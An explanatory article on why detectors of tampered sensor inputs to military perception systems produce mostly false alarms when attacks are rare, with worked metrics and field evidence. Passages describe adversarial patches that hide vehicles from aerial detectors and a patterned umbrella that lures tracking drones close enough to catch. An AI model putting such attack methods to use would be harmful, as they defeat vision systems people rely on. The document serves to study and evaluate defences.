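# The base-rate problem in detecting rare attacks on military perception systems

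## Manipulated sensor inputs, attack detectors and the numbers that describe them

The base-rate problem is a statistical difficulty with alarms for rare events. An alarm that did well in testing can still produce more false alarms than true ones, because even a small error rate applies to a large number of ordinary cases. Doctors face the problem when they screen healthy people for uncommon diseases, and the security researcher Stefan Axelsson applied it to computer intrusion detection in 1999. It also applies to military systems that interpret camera images, radar returns or navigation signals, where developers can add a detector to warn that an opponent has tampered with these inputs.

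### Perception systems and how opponents mislead them

A military perception system turns sensor data into a judgement that a person or another machine can act on, such as that a tank is at a certain spot, a radar return is an armed drone, or an aircraft is at certain coordinates. For images, the usual tool is an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. As the roboticist Geert De Cubber explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, developers train the network on a very large number of labelled images, from which it learns which colours, patterns and textures go with each label. The network may fail to recognise an object that looks unlike its training images, and an opponent can exploit that.

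A manipulated input is sensor data that an opponent has altered, or a scene an opponent has arranged, to make a perception system err. An adversarial patch, for example, is a printed or displayed pattern designed to make an image-recognition model miss or mislabel an object. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed a patch measuring about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and laid it on a car roof. In aerial images, the detector's confidence that an object was present fell to between roughly 20% and 34% of its usual level. They designed the patch with full access to the detector's internals, access that an opponent in the field may lack.

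Russia launches cheap unarmed decoy drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, alongside its armed Shaheds. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly. According to Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, this makes their radar signature close enough to a Shahed's for defenders to treat them as threats.

An opponent can falsify the satellite navigation signal itself. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones* describes this technique, called spoofing, as manipulating navigation data so that a system computes a false location. Höller (2026) reported in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that a Ukrainian official blamed Russian spoofing for Ukrainian drones hitting Baltic countries instead of targets in Russia.

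In 2026 zebra stripes appeared on Russian military trucks in Ukraine, and experts told RFE/RL that the stripes were meant to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. An image of such a truck is a manipulated input, even if nobody optimised the stripes against a particular model. A clean input is sensor data that no opponent has manipulated, however unusual it looks, so an image of a civilian lorry with a striped company livery is clean. It is also a hard negative, meaning a clean input that resembles a manipulated one.

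### What an attack detector adds

An attack detector is software that reduces each input to a perception system to a score and raises an alarm if the score suggests manipulation. *AutoDetect*, a method for military images by Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO, gets its score from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A network trained on ordinary images tends to rebuild an adversarial patch badly, so a large error in one slice of the rebuilt image suggests a patch. The TNO team built the method to find images that an opponent has planted in training data, but an opponent could also fix patches of this kind to a tank or a building.

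The detector then compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher. The alarm either prompts a person to look again or switches the system to a fallback mode. Militarnyi reports that ship crews in the Baltic already make this kind of switch manually, changing to backup navigation when satellite positions go wrong.

Choosing a lower threshold catches more manipulated inputs but also flags more clean ones. Any claim about how good a detector is therefore has to cover both missed attacks and false alarms, and the many measures in use differ mainly in how they combine the two.

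### One set of counts

Nearly all of these measures can be defined with one example from Shelley Cazares of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre that advises the government. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2017) imagines a machine that screens air cargo for explosives. Trained staff examine every item it flags, and everything else goes onto the aircraft. The machine screens 10,100 items, of which 100 contain a threat. It flags 90 of the threats and misses 10. Of the 10,000 harmless items, it flags 500 and passes 9,500.

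The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all inputs that are manipulated. For the screener, it is the share of items that contain a threat, which is 100 in 10,100, or about 1%. It is a property of the cargo and does not depend on the machine.

The detection rate is the share of threats that raise an alarm, 90 of 100, or 90%. Other texts call it the true-positive rate, recall, sensitivity or Pd (probability of detection). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise an alarm, 500 of 10,000, or 5%. Defence texts call it Pfa, for probability of false alarm. (One printed equation in the article gives it as 0.50. That is a misprint: the article's own table of counts and an earlier version by Cazares (2015) both give 0.05.)

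Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are true. The machine raised 590 alarms and 90 of them were true, so its precision is 15%.

According to Cazares, developers and operators need different measures. A developer uses the detection rate and the false-positive rate to see how the machine classifies items whose contents the tester already knows. An operator does not know the contents and needs precision to judge whether to believe an alarm. The screener looks strong on the developer's measures, though Cazares adds that missing 10 bombs in 100 may be unacceptable for some missions. Its precision is low, with more than five in six alarms being false.

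The operator's view also includes the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged items that are harmless. For the screener this is 9,500 of 9,510, or 99.9%. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 99.0% of the cargo was harmless before screening.

The base-rate fallacy is judging how far to trust an alarm from the detector's test performance while ignoring how rare the threat is. A person commits it by concluding that an alarm is probably true just because the screener catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags only 5% of harmless items.

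The likelihood ratio, which links the two views, is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. An alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by this number. In this case the odds rise from 100:10,000, or 1:100, to 18:100, which is the same as the ratio of 90 true alarms to 500 false ones. Although an alarm from this machine is strong evidence of a threat, a threat is still unlikely.

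### Which measures move with the base rate

Laboratories often use balanced test sets, which contain about as many manipulated inputs as clean ones. Other test sets are nearly balanced. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, cites intrusion-detection test data in which 40% of the samples were attacks. The table compares the screener's results on Cazares's cargo with those on a balanced set of 100 threats and 100 harmless items, at the same detection and false-positive rates.

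| Measure | Calculation from the cargo counts | Cargo, 1% threats | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90 / 100 | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 500 / 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.90 / 0.05 | 18 | 18 |
| Precision | 90 / 590 | 15% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 9,500 / 9,510 | 99.9% | 90% |
| F1 | 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 500 + 10) | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 9,590 / 10,100 | 95% | 93% |

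The same machine's precision falls from 95% to 15% between the two columns. Cazares does not object to balanced tests, which are an efficient way to measure the detection and false-positive rates. The remedy is to calculate precision from those two rates and a realistic estimate of the base rate. This works only if the harmless items in the test resemble those in service. A false-positive rate measured on easy, clean inputs will be too low for a setting with many hard negatives, whatever the base rate.

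Accuracy, the share of all items that the machine sorts correctly, is nearly useless for evaluating the detection of rare threats. A screener that never raised an alarm would sort 99% of this cargo correctly, giving it higher accuracy than Cazares's machine. Erbacher argues on similar grounds that intrusion detection should stop using accuracy as a measure, since it gives correctly ignoring normal traffic the same weight as detecting an attack.

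F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, an average that stays low if either of the two is low. Because it contains precision, it moves with the base rate. With D for the detection rate, F for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate, the formula in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) comes to:

F1 = 2 / (2 + [F × (1 − b)/b + (1 − D)] / D)

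The term (1 − b)/b, which multiplies the false-positive rate, is the number of clean inputs for each manipulated one. It is 1 in a balanced test and 100 in the cargo example.

A change in the base rate can even reverse a ranking. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points this out and warns that researchers could pick whichever balance favours their own method. Suppose a rival screener flags only 60 of the 100 threats, but just 50 of the 10,000 harmless items. Its F1 is lower than the original screener's on the balanced set (0.75 against 0.92) but higher on the real cargo (0.57 against 0.26).

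### Curves and the areas under them

All the figures so far are for one threshold setting. To describe a detector at every setting, researchers move the threshold from high to low and plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate. This plot is called the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name from radar engineering). Neither axis depends on the base rate, so the curve does not either. But according to *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021), an ROC curve shows little about predictive values such as precision.

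AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random manipulated input above a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The cargo screener's counts do not determine its AUROC, because they fix only one point on the curve, and curves through that point can have areas from 0.855 to 0.995. More importantly in practice, a published AUROC does not determine how many false alarms a detector will raise at the threshold its users choose.

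A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold changes, and it depends on the base rate. At a detection rate of 90%, the screener's precision is 95% on the balanced set and 15% on the cargo. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to calculate the curve for one class ratio from the curve for another, so if a laboratory publishes its curve and its class ratio, readers can recalculate the curve for their own class ratio.

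Researchers disagree about whether to report AUROC or the area under the precision-recall curve when events are rare. A common complaint is that AUROC makes detectors look better than they are and that the precision-recall area is less misleading. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects this, arguing that the precision-recall area tends to be smaller because it measures something else, not because AUROC is inflated. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) likewise finds that AUROC means the same thing at every class balance, but grants that precision-recall curves may better reflect the aims of deployment. AUROC does seem to be a sound measure of how well the scores separate manipulated inputs from normal ones, but an operator who sees an alarm needs to know the precision at the threshold in use and at the base rate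 in the field.

### The trouble with "false alarm rate"

The most natural name for a detector's main defect is also the least reliable. Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, went through papers on intrusion detection and found authors attaching the term "false alarm rate" to several incompatible formulas. Applied to the cargo screener, they give these results:

| What authors have meant by "false alarm rate" | Cargo screener |
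|---|---|
| Share of harmless items that raise an alarm (the false-positive rate) | 5% |
| Average of the false-positive rate and the share of threats missed | 7.5% |
| Share of threats missed | 10% |
| Sum of the false-positive rate and the share of threats missed | 15% |
| Share of alarms that are false | 85% |

Another paper used the term without defining it. Erbacher objects that three of the formulas count misses, which are not alarms.

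"Detection rate" is also used in several ways. Most authors use it for the share of attacks that raise an alarm, which is 90% for the screener. Erbacher also found it used for precision (15%), for the share of harmless items correctly passed (95%) and, in one paper's wording, for something like accuracy (also 95%). One survey, apparently by oversight, compared detection rates from three papers that had each used a different formula. Erbacher advises abandoning both terms and publishing the raw counts. "Detection rate" is probably too common to disappear, but readers can interpret it reliably only when the formula is given with it.

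Defence writing often uses "false alarm rate" in another sense, to mean the number of false alarms per hour, per square kilometre or per metre of road. Cazares notes that defence documents confuse this with both Pfa and precision. The hourly count depends on how much the detector examines as well as how often it errs. If the cargo screener handles 1,000 harmless items an hour, it raises about 50 false alarms an hour, and if it handles 100, it raises about five.

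For some systems, a count of this kind is the only option. Cazares gives the example of a vehicle that searches a road for buried bombs. False alarms are easy to count, but nobody can count the places where the system correctly raised no alarm, because the road isn't divided into separate items. An analyst could divide it into sections, but the false-positive rate would then depend on whether each section was ten metres long or one centimetre. Continuous video and radar have the same problem, since an "input" might be a frame, a second of footage or the whole track of an object.

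Axelsson's terms need translating too. His "false alarm rate" is the false-positive rate, as Erbacher notes, and his "Bayesian detection rate" is precision.

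## The mathematics of alarms for rare attacks

### From test results to precision

Three numbers fix a detector's precision: the base rate b, the detection rate D and the false-positive rate F. Suppose the detector examines N inputs. An opponent has manipulated b × N of them, and the detector flags a share D of those, which makes D × b × N true alarms. The remaining (1 − b) × N inputs are clean, and the detector wrongly flags a share F of those. N cancels out of the precision:

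precision = D × b / [D × b + F × (1 − b)]

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones, instead of by all alarms, gives the general form of the odds rule from the cargo example:

odds of an attack after an alarm = [b / (1 − b)] × [D / F]

The first bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds of an attack before we consider the detector's output. The second is the likelihood ratio.

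*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the base-rate problem with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The prior odds of illness are 1:9,999, and a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 99:9,999, or 1:101, which gives the patient about a 1% chance of being ill.

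Once a detector catches most attacks, lowering F can improve the odds much more than raising D. Doubling D has the same effect on the odds as halving F, but D cannot go above 1, so a detector that already catches 70% of attacks can improve the odds by a factor of at most 1.43 by catching the rest. F can keep falling, and cutting it from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the odds by 100.

The formula also shows that most alarms are true only if F is smaller than D × b / (1 − b). Even a detector that never misses an attack therefore needs a false-positive rate below b / (1 − b), which is almost equal to the base rate when attacks are rare. *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance* (Matthews, *Significance*, 2025) applies this to earthquake prediction. The chance that a major earthquake strikes a given city in a given week is far below 1%. Even a warning sign that came before every earthquake would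 therefore give mostly false alarms unless it appeared in a still smaller share of the weeks without an earthquake, and nothing known about rock under stress makes that plausible.

Matthews also reports a rule of thumb from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. If the base rate is lower than both the false-positive rate and the share of attacks missed, an alarm is more likely to be false than true. The rule works without exact figures. A buyer told that a detector misses "a few per cent" of attacks and wrongly flags "about one per cent" of clean inputs can conclude that most alarms will be false if fewer than one input in a hundred is manipulated.

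### Axelsson's computer network

Axelsson studied intrusion detection, in which software reads a computer's activity logs and warns of break-ins. He imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Such a site might log a million audit records a day, each noting one action on a machine. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and, drawing on an earlier study of the traces intruders leave, ten records per intrusion. Twenty of the million records therefore come from attacks, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

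He treated each block of ten records as one event, so the detector makes 100,000 decisions a day, two of which concern an intrusion. The table gives the precision under his assumptions.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision, all attacks detected | Precision, 70% detected | Precision, 10% detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% | 17% |
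| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms are true (Axelsson rounds this down to 66%). At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are true. A detector with that higher rate would classify 99.9% of clean events correctly but still raise 100 false alarms a day, and at most two true ones.

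In the table, cutting false positives raises precision much more than improving detection does. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases precision from 12% to 17%. Keeping detection at 70% and cutting false positives tenfold increases it to 58%. A detector that misses nine attacks in ten can match the precision of one that catches every attack if its false-positive rate is ten times lower, though few sites would accept so many missed attacks.

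Axelsson did not expect the base-rate problem to ease over time. Faster computers write more log records, and he saw no reason for intrusions to increase at the same pace, so the base rate would tend to fall. The base rate would no longer be a problem if attacks made up about 30% of activity, but he notes that a site attacked that often would have a different serious problem.

In the 1999 paper, Axelsson doubted that any real detector could reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the attacks. He checked this against three published studies in a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using a target of 70% detection at 1 false positive in 100,000 events. Where a study gave a range, he used the figure most favorable to the detector.

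The detectors were of two main types: signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, and anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal and flag departures from it, as TNO's autoencoder does to find adversarial patches. All the anomaly detectors in the comparison had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Across the whole comparison, several systems missed the target by a factor of ten to a thousand, and some of those also detected less than 70% of attacks. Axelsson estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. Three systems came close to the target. One was the top performer in a test of signature detectors that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the other two learned patterns in the requests that programs make to an operating system.

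Axelsson was unsure how far to trust the good DARPA result. The laboratory had generated its background traffic artificially, modelling it on traffic at a US Air Force base, and export rules kept him from examining the data. He was suspicious because the detectors' detection rates dropped sharply on attacks they had not seen before, while their false-positive rates hardly changed. He guessed that the testers had changed the attacks between the training data and the test data but left the ordinary traffic much as it was. If so, the test would never expose a detector with too narrow a model of normal traffic to the unfamiliar but harmless traffic that causes false alarms in service.

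McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, found no published evidence that anyone had checked whether the test's artificial traffic triggered false alarms as real traffic does. Real networks carry a good deal of malformed but innocent data, and the simulation apparently had little of it. The files McHugh examined also suggested traffic of only a few tens of kilobits per second for a site with hundreds of workstations, whereas an engineering school with about a thousand machines carried some 10 megabits per second. Since false alarms rise with traffic, a busy site would probably see more of them per day than the test recorded.

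DARPA sponsored a second evaluation in 1999, and Lippmann, Haines and colleagues reported fewer than ten false alarms a day in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, then built a crude detector that should not have worked. It checked a single byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if the byte had a value absent from the training data. Using only the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which would have been competitive with the best entries in the original evaluation.

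The detector caught attacks in the simulation because the clean training traffic contained only 29 outside addresses, so an attacker's address nearly always looked new. Mahoney and Chan recorded real traffic at their own university's server and found 24,924 outside addresses in it. When they mixed this traffic into the simulation, the same detector caught nothing. Several of their own more elaborate detectors had also relied partly on this accident, though this doesn't show that the serious entries did. Axelsson's low requirement for F is therefore only part of the difficulty, because a detector can appear to meet it in a test when it doesn't.

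### When the number of alarms is the problem

A commander cannot work out from precision alone how many people are needed to handle the alarms. Axelsson's officer could in principle look into 100 false alarms a day. Axelsson objected to that rate because an officer who finds two real intrusions among a hundred alarms will soon stop looking.

Erbacher works out a case in which nobody could keep up even with perfect patience. It starts from a network that received 2.5 terabytes of data a day in 2011 and a detector with a false-positive percentage of 0.37, close to the best that he found in published work. (This is the share of all packets wrongly flagged, which is nearly the same as the false-positive rate when attacks are rare.) The steps are short:

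| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.5 terabytes a day, divided by 24 | about 104 gigabytes an hour |
| Divided by 871 bytes per packet | about 120 million packets an hour |
| 0.37% wrongly flagged | about 443,000 false alarms an hour |
| Divided by 12 alarms per analyst per hour | about 37,000 analysts on duty |
| Four shifts | about 148,000 analysts employed |

Halving or doubling any of the inputs would not change the conclusion, and Erbacher asks readers to consider only the order of magnitude. For one analyst to keep up with the false alarms, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 12 packets in 120 million, or one in ten million. Axelsson's standard of 1 in 100,000, which gave his small site one false alarm a day, would produce about 1,200 an hour on this network and occupy 100 analysts.

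The calculation assumes that an analyst handles every flagged packet as a separate case. Grouping packets into sessions would cut the load, as Erbacher grants, and so would removing duplicate alarms. Some researchers argue that an experienced analyst can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. Erbacher replies that nobody has tested this, because papers report the number of false positives and almost never describe what they were. That complaint seems fair, since the staffing estimate depends on how long each alarm takes. At 12 alarms an hour, an analyst has five minutes for each. If most took five seconds, the staff needed would shrink to a small fraction of the figure above, though it would still be far larger than any network employs.

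Erbacher estimated that false-positive percentages had fallen by at most a factor of ten in the nearly twenty years after Axelsson's paper, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

### A drone camera

The same calculation applies to a camera on a surveillance drone. Suppose that an attack detector examines ten images a second during ten hours of flying, and that 60 of the 360,000 images show a vehicle with an adversarial patch. The detector catches 95% of manipulated images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, which would be respectable in a laboratory test. These figures are invented for illustration, and the base rate in particular is a guess.

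The detector flags 57 of the 60 manipulated images. It also flags 1% of the 359,940 clean ones, or about 3,600. So 57 of the 3,656 alarms are true, a precision of 1.6%. In odds, the prior of 1:5,999 times a likelihood ratio of 95 is about 1:63, or about 63 false alarms for every true one. The crew hears an alarm about every ten seconds.

Perfect detection would add three true alarms and leave precision at 1.6%. To raise precision to 50%, the developers would have to cut false alarms to 57, a false-positive rate of 57 / 359,940, or about 1.6 in 10,000. That is 63 times lower than the original rate. For 90% precision, the rate would have to be about 1.8 in 100,000.

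The calculations so far count images, but a crew may care more about vehicles, or about whether a flight encountered any attack at all. Axelsson faced the same difficulty with his ten-record events and conceded that he had "somewhat skirted the issue". Suppose the drone watches a busy road, so that each image shows one vehicle and each vehicle stays in view for 60 images. The 360,000 images then show 6,000 vehicles, and all 60 manipulated images show the same one. Suppose also that the ten hours are ten one-hour sorties, and that a vehicle or a sortie counts as flagged if any of its images raises an alarm.

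The outcome then depends on how strongly the detector's errors are correlated across images of the same vehicle. At one extreme, they depend only on the vehicle, so a lorry with an odd paint scheme sets off an alarm in every image and an ordinary lorry never does. At the other, the errors in each image are independent. Real video lies somewhere between, because consecutive images look much alike.

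| What is counted | Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1 in 6,000 | 57 | 3,600 | 1.6% |
| Vehicles, if mistakes stick to the vehicle | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 | 60 | 1.6% |
| Vehicles, if each image is independent | 1 in 6,000 | 1 | about 2,700 | 0.04% |
| Sorties, on either assumption | 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The detector is identical in every row. If its mistakes stick to vehicles, counting vehicles leaves precision where it was and cuts the number of cases to check from about 3,700 to 61. If they are independent, 60 chances to err give a clean vehicle a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, and a flag on a vehicle means almost nothing. (A crew in that position would do better to require several alarms before flagging a vehicle.)

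Counting sorties instead of images raises the base rate from one in 6,000 to one in ten, but it doesn't make the alarms more useful here. Practically every sortie produces a false alarm, so the detector flags all ten, and its 10% precision is the same as the base rate. A commander who heard that a sortie had set off the detector would be no better able to judge whether it had been attacked.

The false-positive rate needed for 50% precision also changes. For sorties, it is about 2 in 10,000 if mistakes recur across images of the same vehicle, which is close to the figure for images, but about 3 in a million if mistakes are independent from image to image. A requirement such as "most alarms must be true" therefore has no definite meaning until someone defines what counts as one alarm, and a supplier could meet it under one definition while failing it badly under another.

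### Whether a mostly false alarm is worth answering

Whether a false-positive rate is acceptable depends on what people do in response to an alarm and how burdensome that response is, so a detector with a precision of 1.6% may still be useful. Biggio is more pessimistic in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (2024), where he writes that very rare attacks typically make even extremely low false-positive rates unacceptable in many security applications.

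Doctors settled the matter for their own field some time ago. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient, given the benefits and risks of treatment and the reliability of the test. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, gives the simplest form of the rule, which carries over directly to alarms. Let a needless response cost C, and let a correct response save L. If a share q of alarms is true, responding to an alarm gains q × L on average and loses (1 − q) × C. The gain is larger whenever

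q > C / (C + L)

If checking an image takes someone a few seconds and missing a patch can mean losing a vehicle, L may be very large compared with C. If L is 100C, the threshold is 1 / 101, or just under 1%, and the drone detector's 1.6% is above it. Responding to all of its alarms saves 57 × 100C = 5,700C and wastes about 3,600C on false alarms.

In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) argue against Axelsson's approach. They think a detector should be judged by the expected cost of using it, which combines the ROC curve with the base rate and the cost of each kind of mistake. They reject judging it by its false-alarm rate, its distance from some required rate, or the area under the ROC curve.

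One worked example uses simulated Air Force traffic from 1998, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions, or about 6.5 in 100,000. The assumed loss from failing to respond to an intrusion is 500 times the loss from responding to a false alarm. Under that assumption, the best setting for one detector catches 72% of intrusions and wrongly flags 15 sessions in 100,000. This produces about 31 true alarms and 99 false ones a day, a precision of 24%, well above the 0.2% needed to justify responding. If responding to a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss per session is about 0.009 with the detector and 0.033 if the administrator ignores every alarm.

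The detector curve in this example resembles one measured in the DARPA test, so McHugh's doubts about the test traffic apply to it too. But the conclusion would still hold if the real false-positive rate were ten times higher. Precision would drop to 3%, which is fifteen times what the rule requires.

Ulvila and Gaffney also derive the range of costs over which a detector is worth having. Below that range, it is better to ignore the alarms, and above it, it is better to respond to every input, flagged or not. For the drone's images, L must be between 63 and about 119,000 times C. A detector whose alarms are 98% false can therefore improve decisions across a very broad range of stakes, but not when a needless response costs more than 1/63 of what a correct one saves.

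The rule is sound, but its result depends on the numbers put into it, and the drone example shows how easily these can be wrong. The saving of 5,700C counted each of the 57 true alarms as a separate rescue. If all 57 concern the same vehicle, a correct response saves L only once, or 100C, while false alarms waste about 3,600C, so answering every alarm is no longer worthwhile. Grouping the alarms by vehicle can make it worthwhile again if the detector repeatedly misjudges the same vehicles. In that case, 60 needless responses waste 60C, against an expected saving of 95C. If the mistakes are independent of one another, there are about 2,700 needless responses, and answering the detector is not worthwhile even with grouping.

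The rule also ignores the limits of operators' attention, which is a larger omission. It treats C as fixed, the same for the thousandth alarm as for the first. An operator who gets an alarm every ten seconds has no time for anything else, so C should include the harm from whatever the operator misses while checking. Past a certain rate, no one is free to check the next alarm, and an unanswered alarm prevents no loss, however large L is. Operators may also come to distrust a detector that is usually wrong and stop responding properly even to true alarms, in which case q × L overstates the gain.

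There are other policies between responding to every alarm and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes that an administrator wait a calculated time after an alarm before acting on it. In simulations, a simplified version of this policy did better than acting after a set number of alarms. Waiting suits network security because a suspicious user will keep producing evidence, but it is less useful to a drone crew that has a vehicle in view for six seconds.

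Ulvila and Gaffney also assume that a response is immediate and effective. To respond effectively to a true alarm about a patch, the crew would need to know what the patch was hiding, and a warning that an image is untrustworthy may not tell them. In that case, L in the rule is smaller than the value of the vehicle at stake, perhaps much smaller.

The problem is most serious when the response to an alarm is itself dangerous. A second look at an image takes only seconds, but breaking off an attack or switching off automatic target recognition mid-engagement may do as much harm as the manipulation would have. Firing on a vehicle because its markings look like a disguise may do much more. If C equals L, precision has to exceed 50%. If C is ten times L, precision has to exceed 91%, and the drone's detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6 in 100,000, less than 1/600 of its current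 rate.

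## Evidence on how often perception systems are attacked

The drone example assumed that one image in 6,000 showed a patch, and there seems to be no public measurement to replace that guess. There are many measurements for satellite navigation, and those from around the Baltic show interference on more than a quarter of flights in a bad month. The contrast arises partly because some attacks are much easier than others, and partly because people count different things.

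### What counts as an attack, and what to count

Whether an input is manipulated depends on the opponent's intent, which a camera cannot record. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes how crews on both sides in Ukraine have fitted vehicles with nets, spikes and cages as protection against drones. A caged tank may look nothing like the tanks in a training set, but if its crew built the cage to stop a warhead, the image is clean and a hard negative. The image would be manipulated if the crew draped a net over the same tank to hide it from a drone's camera. An analyst who counts every net and decoy as manipulation will find a far higher base rate than one who counts only patches optimised against a particular model.

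The unit matters as much. The drone's base rate, for example, rose to one in ten when it was calculated per sortie. Official records of GPS interference also count different things. *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025) reports a joint finding by Sweden, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states that interference affected nearly 43,000 flights in their region in April 2025. Latvia's air traffic company registered 109 cases in Latvian airspace that month, according to *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (BB.LV, 2026). *More on Suspected Russian GPS Interference in the Baltic* (The Map Room, 2025) notes that Sweden's transport agency had received 733 reports in 2025 by 28 August. Latvia and Sweden are only part of the region, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. Either a single "case" or "report" must cover many flights,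 or most affected flights must go uncounted.

### Whether patches work outside the laboratory

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, examined whether attacks that hide objects from AI would be practical in war. They imagined the US military searching for a valuable enemy asset with systems that read camera images, radar images and intercepted communications. They assumed the enemy could change the physical scene or its own transmissions but could not break into American computers, reasoning that an enemy with that access could do more harm in other ways than by altering pixels. They left decoys for later work, so the study does not cover attacks that create false targets.

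They concluded that such attacks pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. They argued that an attacker usually needs either too much knowledge of the target model or a means of delivery that is impractical in the field.

Zhang and colleagues' own evidence on how much an attacker's knowledge of the model matters is mixed. They attacked a simple classifier that was trained on a standard set of tiny images and was right 73% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had an exact copy of the model and to 18%, only ten percentage points higher, when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. The researchers suggest that the images may have been so uniform that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the real one. A military model could be harder to imitate, but they did not test one.

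Delivering an attack looks like the bigger obstacle. In trials with a camera drone, printed patches stopped working against object detectors once the drone climbed above about 100 feet. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against an aircraft watching from a realistic distance, which is too large for a moving vehicle. They also calculate that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would still let the detector identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. This assumes that errors are independent from frame to frame, which is probably not true of real video. Woo and Lee's car-roof patch, little more than a metre long, suggests that Zhang and colleagues were too quick to rule out mobile vehicles, at least when the attacker has full access to the detector.

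Adding small simulated reflectors to vehicles in radar images reduced a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. This score combines how well the detector finds vehicles and how well it identifies them. Retraining on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. The reflectors would also draw attention to the vehicles they were meant to hide.

RAND's statement that conventional methods are often cheaper and more effective is based on an audio experiment. A speaker-identification system named the right person 82% of the time. An optimised attack reduced this to 70%, plain static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. Making the recording quieter reduced it to 75%, and was the only conventional method that did less harm than the optimised attack. RAND ran no such comparison for cameras, where the conventional methods would be camouflage and concealment. A similar result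 is plausible for cameras. If it holds, most manipulated images in a war would show paint and netting, and very few would show optimised patches.

Five of the same researchers give a fuller account of the camera trials. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, had a drone film a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert. They collected 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet, with printed patches of up to 4 feet square on the Jeep or along its route, and ran four detectors on the footage. The team could not find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. (The RAND report shows frames from about 100 feet in which a detector split the patched Jeep into two objects. That is an error, but the Jeep did not disappear.)

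The patches did trigger false detections in close-up phone photographs, as did digital copies pasted into the desert images. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the problem, because shrinking the patch by about a tenth removed its effect in one digital test. They tested one vehicle at one site with one published attack method, judged some results by eye, and used detectors trained on other kinds of scene. The trials are good evidence that a patch can fail badly outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence that a determined opponent could not make one work.

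At close range, physical attacks have done much better. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested an umbrella with a printed pattern against drones that follow a person automatically. The pattern makes the drone fly close enough for someone to catch or hit it. The team tried it on three consumer drones, ten flights each, without access to their tracking software.

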